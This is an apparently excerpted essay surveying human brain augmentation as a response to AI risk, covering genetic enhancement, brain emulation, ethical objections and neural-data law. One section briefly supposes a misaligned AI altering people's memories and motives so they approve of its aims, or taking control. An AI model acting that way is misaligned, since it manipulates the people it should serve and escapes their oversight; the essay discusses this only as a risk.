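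He also hopes that millions of very able people would cure diseases and create abundance, leaving less reason to take the risk of developing AI. That might weaken the public case for AI, but companies would still want AI workers because they could copy them cheaply and run them all night.

One of his replies is that smarter AI developers would be more likely to stop. Someone who understands how viruses spread will recoil from a used needle, even though the danger is invisible. He argues that people who could easily follow the consequences of building a superintelligence would likewise feel the danger as well as know the arguments. Other developers would also find it harder to dismiss a warning from many people who clearly understood AI better than they did.

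Leading AI scientists offer some evidence on this, but it is mixed. According to *The Problem*, an online case for strict limits on AI, the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. So very able people can see the danger, but they may still decide that they are the right ones to handle it. Sutskever signed in 2023 and co-founded a company to build superintelligence the following year.

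### Intelligence without wisdom or good will

A more basic worry is that augmentation would increase people's power without improving how they use it. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Augmentation would probably aim at IQ because IQ is easy to measure. Alignment also requires patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, and he expects these traits to correlate less with IQ than technical skill does. His definition of intelligence leaves out kindness and conscientiousness.

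In part 1 he replies that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks too, and that even good values depend on understanding the world. More intelligence should therefore help people with all three. This is plausible for people who already want to act well, but intelligence also helps selfish people pursue their aims.

A reader of part 2 raised the harder case of people who already have very high IQs. The reader first estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risk from AI. Most of them might never have considered it ten years ago, but that was a much weaker excuse by 2026. The reader concluded that the ability to see what matters most and act on it has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. After another commenter objected that the estimate ignored differences between countries, the reader cut it to several million, which hardly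 affects the argument.

The inference is uncertain, because some of these people have considered the risk and think it exaggerated, and others may reasonably believe they have nothing to add. Still, the pattern fits the studies of gifted children, in which ability made many careers possible and interests helped determine which one people chose. Benson-Tilsen replied that it was a good question and that he was still thinking it through. His provisional answer is that it would also be valuable to improve other traits, for example through good parenting, and to raise augmented children in a healthy intellectual culture.

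### Who would hold the power

Augmented people might use their advantage to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares, who imagine a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses, accept that this fear is reasonable. They consider the problem manageable if the team's members are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives. They claim only that this is more feasible than controlling a superintelligence nobody understands, not that it would be easy.

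Benson-Tilsen would rely on wide access to the technology. Societies usually restrain their worst members because a moral majority outnumbers them. A technology that strengthens only a few people weakens that restraint, but wide access would strengthen the majority too.

The two safeguards are hard to combine. A small team chosen for good character would concentrate power, while open access would spread power but give up control over who becomes more intelligent. Even open access would probably begin with a small group, since new medical technology is usually expensive at first. Benson-Tilsen worries that an early cohort could become a close community whose members made the same mistakes and failed to correct one another. Everyone else might trust them too much, and they might persuade society to let them build advanced AI.

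### Why the plan depends on a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares say their plan can't run alongside AI development, because even researchers well above Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment quickly under the pressure of an arms race. It would take many such researchers, working for years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares also say it is very uncertain whether augmentation would work at all, and present it as the most promising of several options that deserve investment. Benson-Tilsen goes further and calls augmentation the only way forward for humanity.

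He is less strict about the halt, because he thinks advanced AI could arrive within ten years or take many decades. A commenter on part 2 guessed that AI would match people in 5 to 20 years and that useful augmentation would take about 50. Benson-Tilsen answered that strong genetic augmentation might become technically possible in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding, though the children would still have to grow up. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a set of replies to the same objection, adds that visible progress on augmentation might weaken the motive to build human-level AI.

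A world able to stop AI for decades might still need more intelligent people, because the halt may not last. Benson-Tilsen describes any delay as unstable and says nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone to refrain from building advanced AI for a hundred years. Augmentation would give people a way to use the time and to end the halt safely.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who reject augmentation to support a halt to AI development anyway, and to argue later about whether augmentation should be illegal or subsidised. They would want the halt even if augmentation proved impossible, and they don't expect augmentation to save anyone unless the halt comes first.

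## The view that advanced AI comes first and could then redesign brains

People who hold this view expect advanced AI to arrive before anyone can raise human intelligence by much, because brain research is slow and nobody has halted AI development. They still hope for augmentation, because a capable enough AI could do the research itself and might change brains far more deeply than today's drugs, implants or gene editing can. If so, the best route to much more capable people is to build the AI safely and then use its help.

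### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system. What people can sense, remember and work out depends on how their neurons connect and behave, so the right physical changes would give them new abilities.
2. The brain's present design is not the best possible.
3. Other animals have senses that people lack. Sharks detect electric fields, bats locate insects by echo, and bees see ultraviolet light.
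4. A sufficiently capable designer could work out which changes to make, and could carry them out.

Few neuroscientists would dispute that the brain is a physical system, and its design has limits. *Plenty of room above us*, an online essay comparing brains with machines, points out that a brain can't quickly do any calculation that takes more than about a hundred steps in a row. The skull and the body's energy supply also limit how many neurons a person can have. These limits suggest that a better thinking device could exist, but they don't suggest that anyone could turn a living brain into one.

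The animals show that nervous tissue can support senses people don't have. But a shark's electric sense develops along with its brain, whereas an adult human would have to add one to a brain that developed without it.

The argument depends mostly on the designer having both knowledge and tools. An AI might know exactly which connections to change but have no way to change them without damaging the brain.

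### What a new sense or limb would take

Suppose an adult wanted to feel electric fields as a shark does, or to control a third arm while still controlling the other two, which researchers call motor augmentation. Either project would involve six steps.

| Step | Electric sense | Third arm | What it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or effector | Detectors on the skin | A robotic arm | Tools, many of which exist |
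| Pathway | Many channels into the brain | Channels out to the arm, and others back to report its position | New tools |
| Cortex with a suitable map | An area laid out by where each signal comes from | An area laid out by movements of the arm | Knowledge and new tools |
| Links to memory and planning | Connections that let the person recognise a signal and act on it | Connections that let the person plan with three arms | Knowledge and new tools |
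| Learning | Practice at telling signals apart | Practice at moving all three arms together | Time in a living person |
| Testing | Checks that the sense works and nothing else has got worse | The same checks, and proof that the arm never moves unbidden | Time in many living people |

The designer would have to decide which part of the brain should handle the new signals. Cortex that already has another function might do it, and people and animals have learned to use some artificial senses and limbs this way. But a larger addition might weaken an existing ability. New tissue would avoid that problem but would need blood, energy and space inside the skull.

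The new area would also have to connect to the rest of the brain to be useful. In a developing brain, nerve fibres follow chemical signals to their targets, often over short distances. In an adult, they might have to cross several centimetres of mature tissue and find the right neurons among billions.

One change to a brain can also require others. *Changing Emotions* (Yudkowsky, 2009) discusses a man who wants to become a woman for a week, in brain as well as body. Even for the new body alone, his brain would need new maps of touch and movement, and if he were a martial artist, he would need another year of practice unless an AI adjusted his skills. Yudkowsky thinks his memories would be harder to handle, because they depend on circuits that would no longer exist in their old form. Keeping the old circuits beside the new ones would produce a more complicated brain than any that evolved.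 Changing the brain gradually wouldn't avoid the difficulty either, since evolution never had to make the halfway stages stable.

One reader objected that Yudkowsky assumed too much about which differences between men and women are in the brain from birth. The engineering problem remains whichever differences are innate. Adding a sense may be easier, because it could leave more of the existing brain unchanged, but there is no working example of a human brain with an electric sense, as there is of a woman's brain.

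An AI would probably help most with knowledge. It could find patterns in existing data that people had missed, and choose the most informative experiments. It could also design better tools, although someone would have to build them and test them in living tissue.

Learning and testing are much harder to speed up. If a graft caused seizures after five years, a one-year trial could easily miss them. Enrolling thousands of volunteers at once would reveal rare side effects sooner, but not those that take years to appear. The AI might look for early warning signs or simulate the change first, but it would need evidence from living brains to know which signs and simulations to trust.

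### Shulman's case for waiting

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, argued for this order of events in March 2023, in a reply to *We have to Upgrade*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The post predicted that people would lose control soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, unless they became superintelligent too. It estimated that upgrading people would take about 15 years, but that they would lose control in about six. It therefore urged more work on brain-computer interfaces.

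In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) agreed that enhancing people could help with alignment if it happened on a large scale before AGI, but he expected little from the available methods by then. He also did not think they would let people keep up with AI for more than "a few weeks or months". AI research would keep improving the machine while the brain stayed much the same, so a combined human and AI would soon be basically an AI system. Augmentation would have to help early, mainly by improving people's initial decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. Advanced AGI could then quickly develop technologies such as whole brain emulation, which Shulman thought would probably be far more powerful than a BCI.

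He was also sceptical of BCIs as a direct tool for alignment. He argued that people shouldn't let an AI they don't trust read from and write to their brains, and that an AI that was trying to help would understand ordinary speech very well. He also thought slow human thinking was a bigger limit than slow communication. But he saw one use for a form of mind-reading: American and Chinese leaders might use it to prove to each other that they were telling the truth about an AGI treaty.

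Shulman doubted that implants could make adults much more intelligent, because many differences in ability arise while the brain is first developing. Genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, so it would matter only if AI were slow to arrive. He considered emulation relatively promising as a project for early AGI, since people could speed up and copy the emulations and gradually enhance them into "enormous superintelligent human-derived minds".

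Another reader of the post thought there was essentially no chance of an upgrade within 15 years, because even a method that already worked reliably in chimpanzees would probably need that long for adaptation to humans, ethical review and trials. The reader could imagine upgrades in 30 years with radical breakthroughs, but expected nearly all such rapid change to come after the creation of a superintelligence that hadn't killed everyone.

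Shulman doesn't specify how fast "quickly" is in his comment, which is only a few paragraphs long. His point about early development also makes it less plausible that an AI could easily redesign the brains of living adults. If much of a person's ability depends on how their brain first grew, changing it later may require rebuilding much of the brain. Rebuilding an emulated brain would be easier because engineers would be editing software.

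### How close emulation is

Emulating a brain in software would remove the slowest steps in redesigning it. Engineers could save a copy before each change and restore it if the change failed. If the emulation ran a thousand times faster than a living brain, ten years of follow-up would take less than four days. But the emulation might be a conscious person, so researchers would have ethical reasons to go more slowly than they could.

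*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal process, from a simulation, which produces the right outputs but not necessarily by the same process. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would recall the event from the same stored memory as the original brain, or report having no memory of it.

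To build an emulation, researchers must record the activity of neurons in a living brain, map the connections between neurons, and use both sets of data to make a working model. Most of the figures below come from the same report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in fine detail | Neurons recorded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
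| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny samples from patients |

The human sample is less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104.

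The best working models are of small animals. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the fruit fly's complete wiring diagram. When they sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the model's activity matched recordings from real flies fairly well. In 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had connected a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which walked, flew, cleaned its legs and found food, according to Holod's *Ученый назвал возможным перенос человеческого сознания в симуляцию* (2026). The company released the work before peer review. Even if other researchers confirm it, the virtual fly could be finding food through different internal processes from those of a real fly.

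Maximilian Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press) describes the closest attempt to simulate a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. But they had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections a real one has. Schons says no existing brain model of any animal includes everything he considers essential, such as hormones and wiring that changes with experience.

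Mapping brains is getting cheaper, partly because AI programs now trace most of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the original roundworm map and $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Schons thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. Mapping a human brain at that rate would cost about $120 billion, but the actual cost would probably be higher because human neurons are larger. He expects the first emulation of a human brain within the next few decades.

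A brain's wiring diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each neuron responds. Researchers can measure both in small animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues see severe physical obstacles to recording every neuron in a mammal's brain. They suggest studying worms, fish and flies to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to larger brains. An advanced AI might find these rules much faster than people could, but it would still need the animal experiments.

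Other researchers are trying to model particular people with less detail. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick argues that measurement limits these "digital twins" more than computing power does (The Brighter Side of News, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). The review suggests combining detailed maps of small regions with statistics about brain circuits and a scan of the person's whole brain. A Stanford project plans to collect data for five years to train a digital twin of the human brain, but doubts remain about its usefulness and feasibility (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). Such models could help medicine without being emulations. But if a person's memories depend on individual connections, a model that fills in those connections from averages would lose the memories.

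### Why partial success could be dangerous

Emulation research could produce dangerous AI long before it produced a copy of anyone. In Shulman's example, a team discovers how the cortex learns, and engineers could then use that discovery to build a new kind of AGI without copying anyone's memories, loyalties or concern for others. A machine may be capable without those details, which would make an emulation a particular, trustworthy person.

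An incomplete emulation might also be useful enough to put to work before it was safe. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warned that emulations could multiply very quickly if computing power were abundant. It would therefore be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable and humane, but gradual progress does not guarantee this.

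Even accurate emulations could set off an intelligence explosion, as Shulman described in a 2008 exchange that appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Once an emulation could design better emulations for less than a human engineer's wages, a project could rent computers and create a research workforce far larger than the human one. If those researchers halved the cost of running an emulation, the same computers could run twice as many, and the larger workforce could look for the next improvement.

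The economist Robin Hanson replied that a company good at making emulations wouldn't necessarily be good at making them cheaper, and that anyone else with money could invest in research too. Shulman answered that the first project would get much more research for its money while it alone knew how to make cheap emulations. Hanson's objection is a good reason to doubt that one project would leave all the others behind, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because several competing projects could all improve quickly.

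Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. One argument for this view is that psychologists already know a lot about people, which would help in choosing whom to emulate and in designing institutions for the emulations. Another is that many fast copies of emulated people could monitor later, less humanlike AI. But in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon said that emulation was not "a stable resting point".

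Having an aligned AI do the research would reduce some of these risks, because the AI could keep dangerous discoveries private and refuse to run unstable emulations. Human teams racing to finish an emulation before AGI would face all of these risks.

### What if the AI isn't aligned?

A misaligned AI would have no reason to improve people's brains for their benefit. It might instead alter their memories and motives so that they approved of whatever it wanted. On this view, today's researchers have to solve alignment, perhaps with help from weaker AI, before advanced AI can be used to make people smarter.

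Defenders can reply that people need not redesign their brains until they have good evidence that the AI is trustworthy, and could then start with voluntary, reversible changes. For example, someone might wear an electric-field detector that signals through the skin, and take it off if it caused trouble. Waiting would also do less harm if an aligned AI were already curing diseases and dealing with other urgent problems.

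This answers the fear of a careless redesign well, but it doesn't protect against an AI that takes control without modifying anyone's brain. It also assumes people could tell when an AI had become trustworthy, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt today's researchers could.

Some changes would be hard to reverse. Removing an implant may not undo the changes the brain made while learning to use it, and grafted neurons may become part of circuits that the person needs. Yudkowsky also warned that someone who makes the wrong change to their emotions "won't want to change back". A person could agree beforehand to have the change undone after a month, but he asked why the altered person should be bound by that earlier wish.

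Emulation is especially hard to reverse. Today's methods for mapping every connection require a dead brain, usually cut into thin slices, so the original person could not return if the copy turned out badly. An AI might eventually invent a scan that leaves the brain alive. Until then, people would have to trust the AI completely before choosing emulation, whereas they could try a new sense for a month and then give it up.

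## The view that healthy brains should not be altered to compete

People who hold this view accept brain surgery, drugs and gene therapy as treatments for illness, but object to using them on healthy people who want an edge over other people or over machines. Some think the wish to redesign human beings is itself a mistake, even if the redesign turns out well. Others worry instead about children who can't consent, people who can't pay, and workers who might have to accept the changes to keep their jobs.

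The medical risks of surgery and gene editing are reason enough for most healthy people to refuse both today. But better technology could reduce those risks, so philosophers often assume that an enhancement is safe and then ask whether any objection remains. The best-known arguments date from the early 2000s and concern competition between people, so they need some changes to apply to competition with AI.

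### Sandel on talents as gifts

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) rejects several common objections to enhancement before giving his own. Some critics say that parents who choose a child's genes take away the child's freedom. Sandel replies that no child chooses their own genes, and that the objection doesn't cover adults who alter themselves. Other critics call enhanced athletes unfair competitors, but athletes with lucky genes already have an advantage. If the concern is that parents would race to buy growth hormone for healthy children, a government could respond by subsidising it for the poor and taxing people who buy extra height.

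Sandel is troubled by the attitude behind enhancement, which he calls a drive to mastery. Nobody fully earns their talents, and he thinks people who remember this are humbler and more generous. Parents learn it by loving children whose qualities they didn't pick. Sandel calls this lesson "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May.

Sandel expects people to blame one another more if talents become a matter of choice. A coach who can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel also expects successful people to feel less obliged to share what they have. He compares this to health insurance, which works because people don't know who will fall ill. If they could find out from genetic tests, the healthy would leave and premiums would rise sharply for everyone else.

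His remarks about stimulants are the most relevant to competition. He says people took the fashionable drugs of the 1960s to escape society's demands, whereas a student who takes Ritalin before an exam is trying to meet them. He calls this kind of enhancement "a bid for compliance". An office worker who got an implant to keep up with AI would also be complying, by changing their brain to suit a job that could have been changed instead.

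The obvious reply to Sandel is that ambitious parents already mould their children with tutors and tennis camps. He agrees, and concludes that much of this high-pressure parenting is wrong too. His position is consistent, but it means his objection isn't specific to altering brains. He also says parents have a duty to develop their children's talents, so some moulding must be acceptable, but he gives no clear way to tell how much.

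His argument about sharing works better for adults who choose their own enhancement than for people whose parents chose it for them. An adult who saved up for an implant might well feel self-made, but a woman whose parents selected her as an embryo did nothing to earn her ability, so she has as much reason to feel lucky as anyone else.

Sandel's examples are taller children and stronger athletes, and people lose little by going without these enhancements. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity's survival may depend on smarter people. Someone who accepts both Sandel's argument and their forecast would have to decide whether humility is worth the extra danger. It's easier to side with Sandel if one doubts that augmentation would make AI safer.

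### The reversal test

Many people feel that a general rise in intelligence would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that this is partly status quo bias, an irrational preference for what already exists. In one of the studies they cite, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to a very reliable supply, 60.2% kept it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% kept the less reliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

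Bostrom and Ord's test, which Benson-Tilsen borrowed for his defence of augmentation, works as follows:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, and suppose that someone expects the change to have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask that person whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If they say yes, ask them to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
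4. If they have no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Suppose a safe treatment would raise the average score on a fixed IQ scale from 100 to 105, and a critic thinks this would make the world worse. The critic probably also thinks that a fall to 95 would be bad. In that case, they believe today's average is the best one between 95 and 105. This could be true, but it would be quite a coincidence.

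Sometimes a critic has a good reason to prefer the present level. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings designed for their present height. Bostrom and Ord don't think similar reasons apply to intelligence. Schools might need new curricula, but they would only have to make that change once, and the benefits would last. The consequences are also uncertain, but unforeseen consequences can be good. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people, without being able to foresee literature or music.

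Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the argument for people who worry about the change itself more than the final level. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower the average IQ from 100 to 95, and nobody can remove it. A safe gene therapy would permanently add 5 points, and most people would agree to use it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so the average will rise to 105. Hardly anyone would put more of the chemical in the water to prevent this. If it's good to let the average reach 105 then, it's hard to see why using the same therapy would be bad without the chemical.

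This is a good answer to someone who simply thinks people are intelligent enough already, but not to every critic. Bostrom and Ord deal only with consequences, so their tests can't refute someone who thinks that designing a child violates the child's rights. They also accept that Sandel may pass, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they have now.

Bostrom and Ord say their test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best level. The test therefore supports a gain of 5 points much better than it supports Benson-Tilsen's target of 105 points above average. A worker can also resent being pressured into having an implant without having any view about the best average IQ.

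### The designed child

Unlike an adult offered an implant, an embryo can't accept or refuse a modification, so someone else has to decide for it. Habermas (2003), in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, thinks doctors may presume the future person's consent only when they are preventing an extreme evil that practically everyone would want to avoid. Preventing a severe inherited disease would qualify, but satisfying a parent's preference for a more musical or mathematical child would not.

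Parents also shape children through upbringing, without asking for the children's consent. Habermas says upbringing is different because parents have to deal with a child who can answer back. A teenager can reject her parents' reasons, and an adult can look back on her childhood and free herself from much of its influence. But she can't do this with genes her parents chose for her, and they can't undo the choice. She may find it hard to see herself as the sole author of her own life.

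Habermas also thinks genetic design would create a new kind of inequality. Children normally grow up to be their parents' equals, but a designed person could never change places with the person who designed her. He worries that this would damage morality's basic assumption that people can treat one another as equals.

Several critics accuse Habermas of assuming that genes determine a person's character. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends him. On her reading, he is concerned with how people understand themselves, so knowing she had been designed might trouble someone even if the design had little effect on her abilities. But then the argument depends on how designed people would feel, and Habermas admits that they might get used to the idea and say "so what?" In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he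 had edited. They are still children, so it's too early to know what they will think about it as adults.

Higher intelligence is also useful in most careers, so choosing it seems to restrict a child less than choosing a talent for the violin. Habermas grants that people may identify more easily with designed abilities than with other designed traits, but he thinks the intention behind the design matters most to the designed person.

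His argument is therefore a serious problem for any plan to create people who will solve alignment. A child in the team of engineered geniuses that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would exist partly because adults needed her to do a job. Even if they truthfully told her that she was free to become a pianist, she would still know what they had hoped for. Habermas relies on Immanuel Kant's rule that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Loving parents might satisfy that rule, but it's less clear that the people who funded the programme would.

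### The case for choosing the best child

The philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks it can be wrong for couples not to choose among the children they could have. In 2001 he proposed a principle he calls Procreative Beneficence, which is quoted in *Savulescu*, a set of University of Maryland course notes. Under this principle, a couple should use what they know to pick a child whose life is likely to go at least as well as any other's. He applies it to genes for intelligence as well as disease, and would allow such selection even if it increased inequality.

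Selecting an embryo avoids part of Habermas's objection, because nobody changes the child's genes. If her parents had chosen another embryo, she would never have been born, rather than being born with different talents. But she might still feel that her parents had picked her for a purpose.

Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, replies that Savulescu confuses having a reason to do something with being obliged to do it. Even the best parents don't do everything they think would be best for their children. Sparrow also argues that Savulescu's principle would make parents complicit in racism and homophobia. If prejudice makes some people's lives worse, parents who want the best life for their child have a reason to avoid having a child who would face it. He thinks an obligation to have the "best" child is much closer to the old eugenics than Savulescu admits.

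The principle looks more reasonable in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, where Savulescu and Kahane (2009) say parents have "a significant moral reason" to select the child likely to enjoy the most well-being. Other reasons, such as the burden of fertility treatment, can outweigh this one. This wording answers Sparrow's first complaint better than his second, because prejudice would still affect which child the parents had reason to choose.

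Savulescu and Kahane's principle is based on well-being, so it favours a higher IQ only as far as it makes the child's life go better. That might justify choosing an embryo with a somewhat higher polygenic score, but not choosing a child likely to be brilliant and miserable to meet the world's need for AI researchers.

### When some people buy an advantage

Some benefits are positional, meaning they depend on being ahead of other people. When ten equally good applicants compete for one job, each has a 10% chance of getting it. If one of them buys an implant that raises her chance to 40%, the other nine each have less than a 7% chance. If all ten buy the implant, each has a 10% chance again, but they have all paid for and undergone brain surgery.

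Some critics think intelligence is mostly a positional good. Bostrom and Ord quote one who argues that if all parents chose cleverer children, no child would gain an advantage. But whichever of the ten applicants got the job would also do useful work in it. If the job were in cancer research, patients might gain a lot from an abler researcher. How much of augmentation's benefit is positional depends on what augmented people do. A programme that produced more scientists would have a better claim to help everyone than one that produced sharper lawyers for opposite sides of the same case.

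A technology that only the rich could buy might still do good overall. Bostrom and Ord apply their test here by asking whether society would be better off if the wealthy had slight brain damage, and whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites had schooling. Most people would say no to both. On this view, the sensible response to unequal access is to make the technology cheaper or provide it through public health care.

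These examples help less when the worry is equality. Bostrom and Ord concede that if people with average lives became more or less intelligent than others, inequality would rise. In that case, the present level is the best one for equality, so someone can oppose change in both directions without being biased. Literacy also differs from genetic enhancement because a poor child can learn to read at any age. Sandel describes the fear that parents could pass on enhancements until the rich and the poor became something like separate subspecies. Public provision would have to begin early to prevent that.

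### When refusing costs a job

Phoenix's prediction that people will get brain chips because their colleagues have them describes the problem well. Some workers take the implant to get ahead, and then others take it to stay employed. Each could agree freely, yet most could end up in a situation they never wanted. Sandel found similar pressure in professional sport, where some teams criticised players for "playing naked" if they took the field without amphetamines or other stimulants.

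Employers already demand things that change people, including years of training, but a worker can't leave an implant in a drawer at night like a company phone. A sacked employee might still need the implant's maker for repairs and software updates. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Gordon and Seth (2024) include autonomy and inequality among the problems they see with implants for healthy people.

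As a compromise, advocates of "cognitive liberty" hold that nobody should force a person to use a technology that acts directly on the brain, or forbid its use as long as it doesn't harm others. This works when a government requires or bans implants. It works less well in a labour market, where every employer can truthfully say that applicants are free to go elsewhere. To protect workers who refuse, a government would probably have to limit what employers can ask for or reward, which would remove some of the advantage that made other people want the implant.

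Athletes can agree to ban a drug and still have a good race, because they compete only with one another. Workers who agreed to refuse implants would still compete with AI. A ban would protect them from pressure to keep up with other workers who had implants, but if implants helped much, it might also leave them less able to compete with AI. People who want to keep healthy brains as they are therefore have good reason to care about how employers use AI, and perhaps about how fast companies develop it.

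### Whether people have to merge

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the writer Émile Torres reject the claim that people must merge with AI to survive. Schneider told the journalist whose article appeared on SoylentNews that the logic was "very twisted". She wants companies to develop AI in ways that protect privacy and help people flourish. If that is possible, people don't need to change themselves to suit whatever AI the companies build.

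Schneider also doubts that merging would count as survival. She imagines a shop called the Center for Mind Design that sells a bundle of brain enhancements called "Merge". She told Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that a customer would gradually move all their mental functions to the cloud over five years. Futurism reports that she warned in the *Financial Times* that merging could amount to "suicide for the human mind", because the person who started might not be the one who finished. If she's right, even a fully informed adult who believed they were buying an upgrade could be making a terrible mistake.

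She doesn't oppose all enhancement. Part of her complaint is that careless companies could ruin it for everyone by using people's thought data to manipulate them. She says this would destroy the future hoped for by transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human beings.

Torres asks who would own the computers that uploaded minds ran on. Ownership would matter even if the rich gave everyone access, because a person who exists as software can't leave the owner's hardware at will. Torres also expects uploaded people to share memories and personality traits so easily that they would become a single hive mind. They would be so unlike us that Torres would classify them as a new species, "digital posthumans". On that account, merging with AI would replace humanity, which is what supporters of merging say they want to avoid.

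The hive mind is the weakest part of this argument. Software can copy files easily, but people could still choose to keep their memories private, as they do with most of what is on their phones. Torres's objections also apply much more to uploading than to an implant that helps someone type. Supporters of merging could accept the implant and refuse the upload, but they would then have to explain how a person with a modest implant could keep up with AI, which was the reason for merging.

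Some opposition comes from outside philosophy. Joe Allen, a conservative who contributes to Steve Bannon's *War Room*, complains in the same SoylentNews article that technologists have told a generation to look forward to being "pets to the machines or to billionaires with machines". Senator Bernie Sanders says the people building AI are doing it for money and power. Distrust from both left and right is a problem for a technology that needs volunteers for brain surgery, though neither man shows that merging would fail.

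### Brain data and the law

A brain-computer interface can't work without recording brain activity, and the company that makes it may want to keep the recordings. SoylentNews quotes Audrey Azoulay, the former head of UNESCO, who wrote that if data is the new oil, brain data is "the crude oil". Companies might use brain data to target advertisements or influence people's behavior.

Governments have only begun to deal with this. In 2025, UNESCO issued a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology. Chile and several American states, both Republican and Democratic, have passed laws on neural data. The MIND Act, a US federal bill, is only a proposal. No international human rights treaty recognises cognitive liberty as a separate right.

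Lawyers and ethicists disagree about what such laws should cover. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, wants separate rules for neural data because it could reveal what a person is thinking and feeling. Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of new technology at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that neural data can't really reveal private thoughts yet, and that companies have other ways to learn anything it does reveal. She would prefer a broader law covering inferences about a person's mental state from any kind of data. For now Wexler has the better argument, because a law that covered only brain signals would not apply to a watch that guessed its owner's stress from their pulse. Farahany's approach will matter more if implants become able to read much more than they can today.

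Neither kind of law would address most of the critics' worries. An employer could prefer applicants with implants without seeing their brain data. A company could keep every recording secret and still send signals into its customers' brains that changed how they felt. People might also sign away their data because the implant wouldn't work otherwise. Privacy law doesn't determine who can afford an implant or whether people should be able to refuse one without losing their jobs.

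Much of the public debate about heritable gene editing concerns safety. According to Wienmeister, the German Ethics Council said in 2019 that germline editing was ethically unacceptable for the time being because nobody could foresee the risks. The council called for an international moratorium on its use in patients, but did not consider the human germline untouchable in principle. Its opinion is not binding, and a law that banned editing for the same reason would lose its justification if editing became safe. Lawmakers who wanted to keep forbidding enhancement would then need an argument like Sandel's or Habermas's. A moratorium on editing also wouldn't stop clinics from ranking unedited embryos by their polygenic scores for IQ. Preventing that would require a separate rule.

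## Whether evolution left room for a smarter brain

The debate over whether to allow augmentation matters only if healthy brains can be improved, and evolution gives one reason to doubt that they can. If a simple change could make people much more intelligent without harm, natural selection should have spread it long ago.

### Algernon's law

At 17, Yudkowsky stated this doubt as a rule in *Algernon's Law* (1996): "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man far more intelligent, but both later lose the gain.

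The argument starts from the enormous growth of our ancestors' brains in a short time, which means that most of what makes people intelligent is recent. Its parts have had little time to become so interdependent that any change would break something, so further improvement should have been fairly easy. If a single mutation could have greatly increased intelligence without drawbacks, its carriers would have had more children and it would have spread. But Yudkowsky thought evolution was now raising average intelligence very slowly at best. He concluded that any simple mutation with a large benefit must have side effects that left its carriers with fewer descendants.

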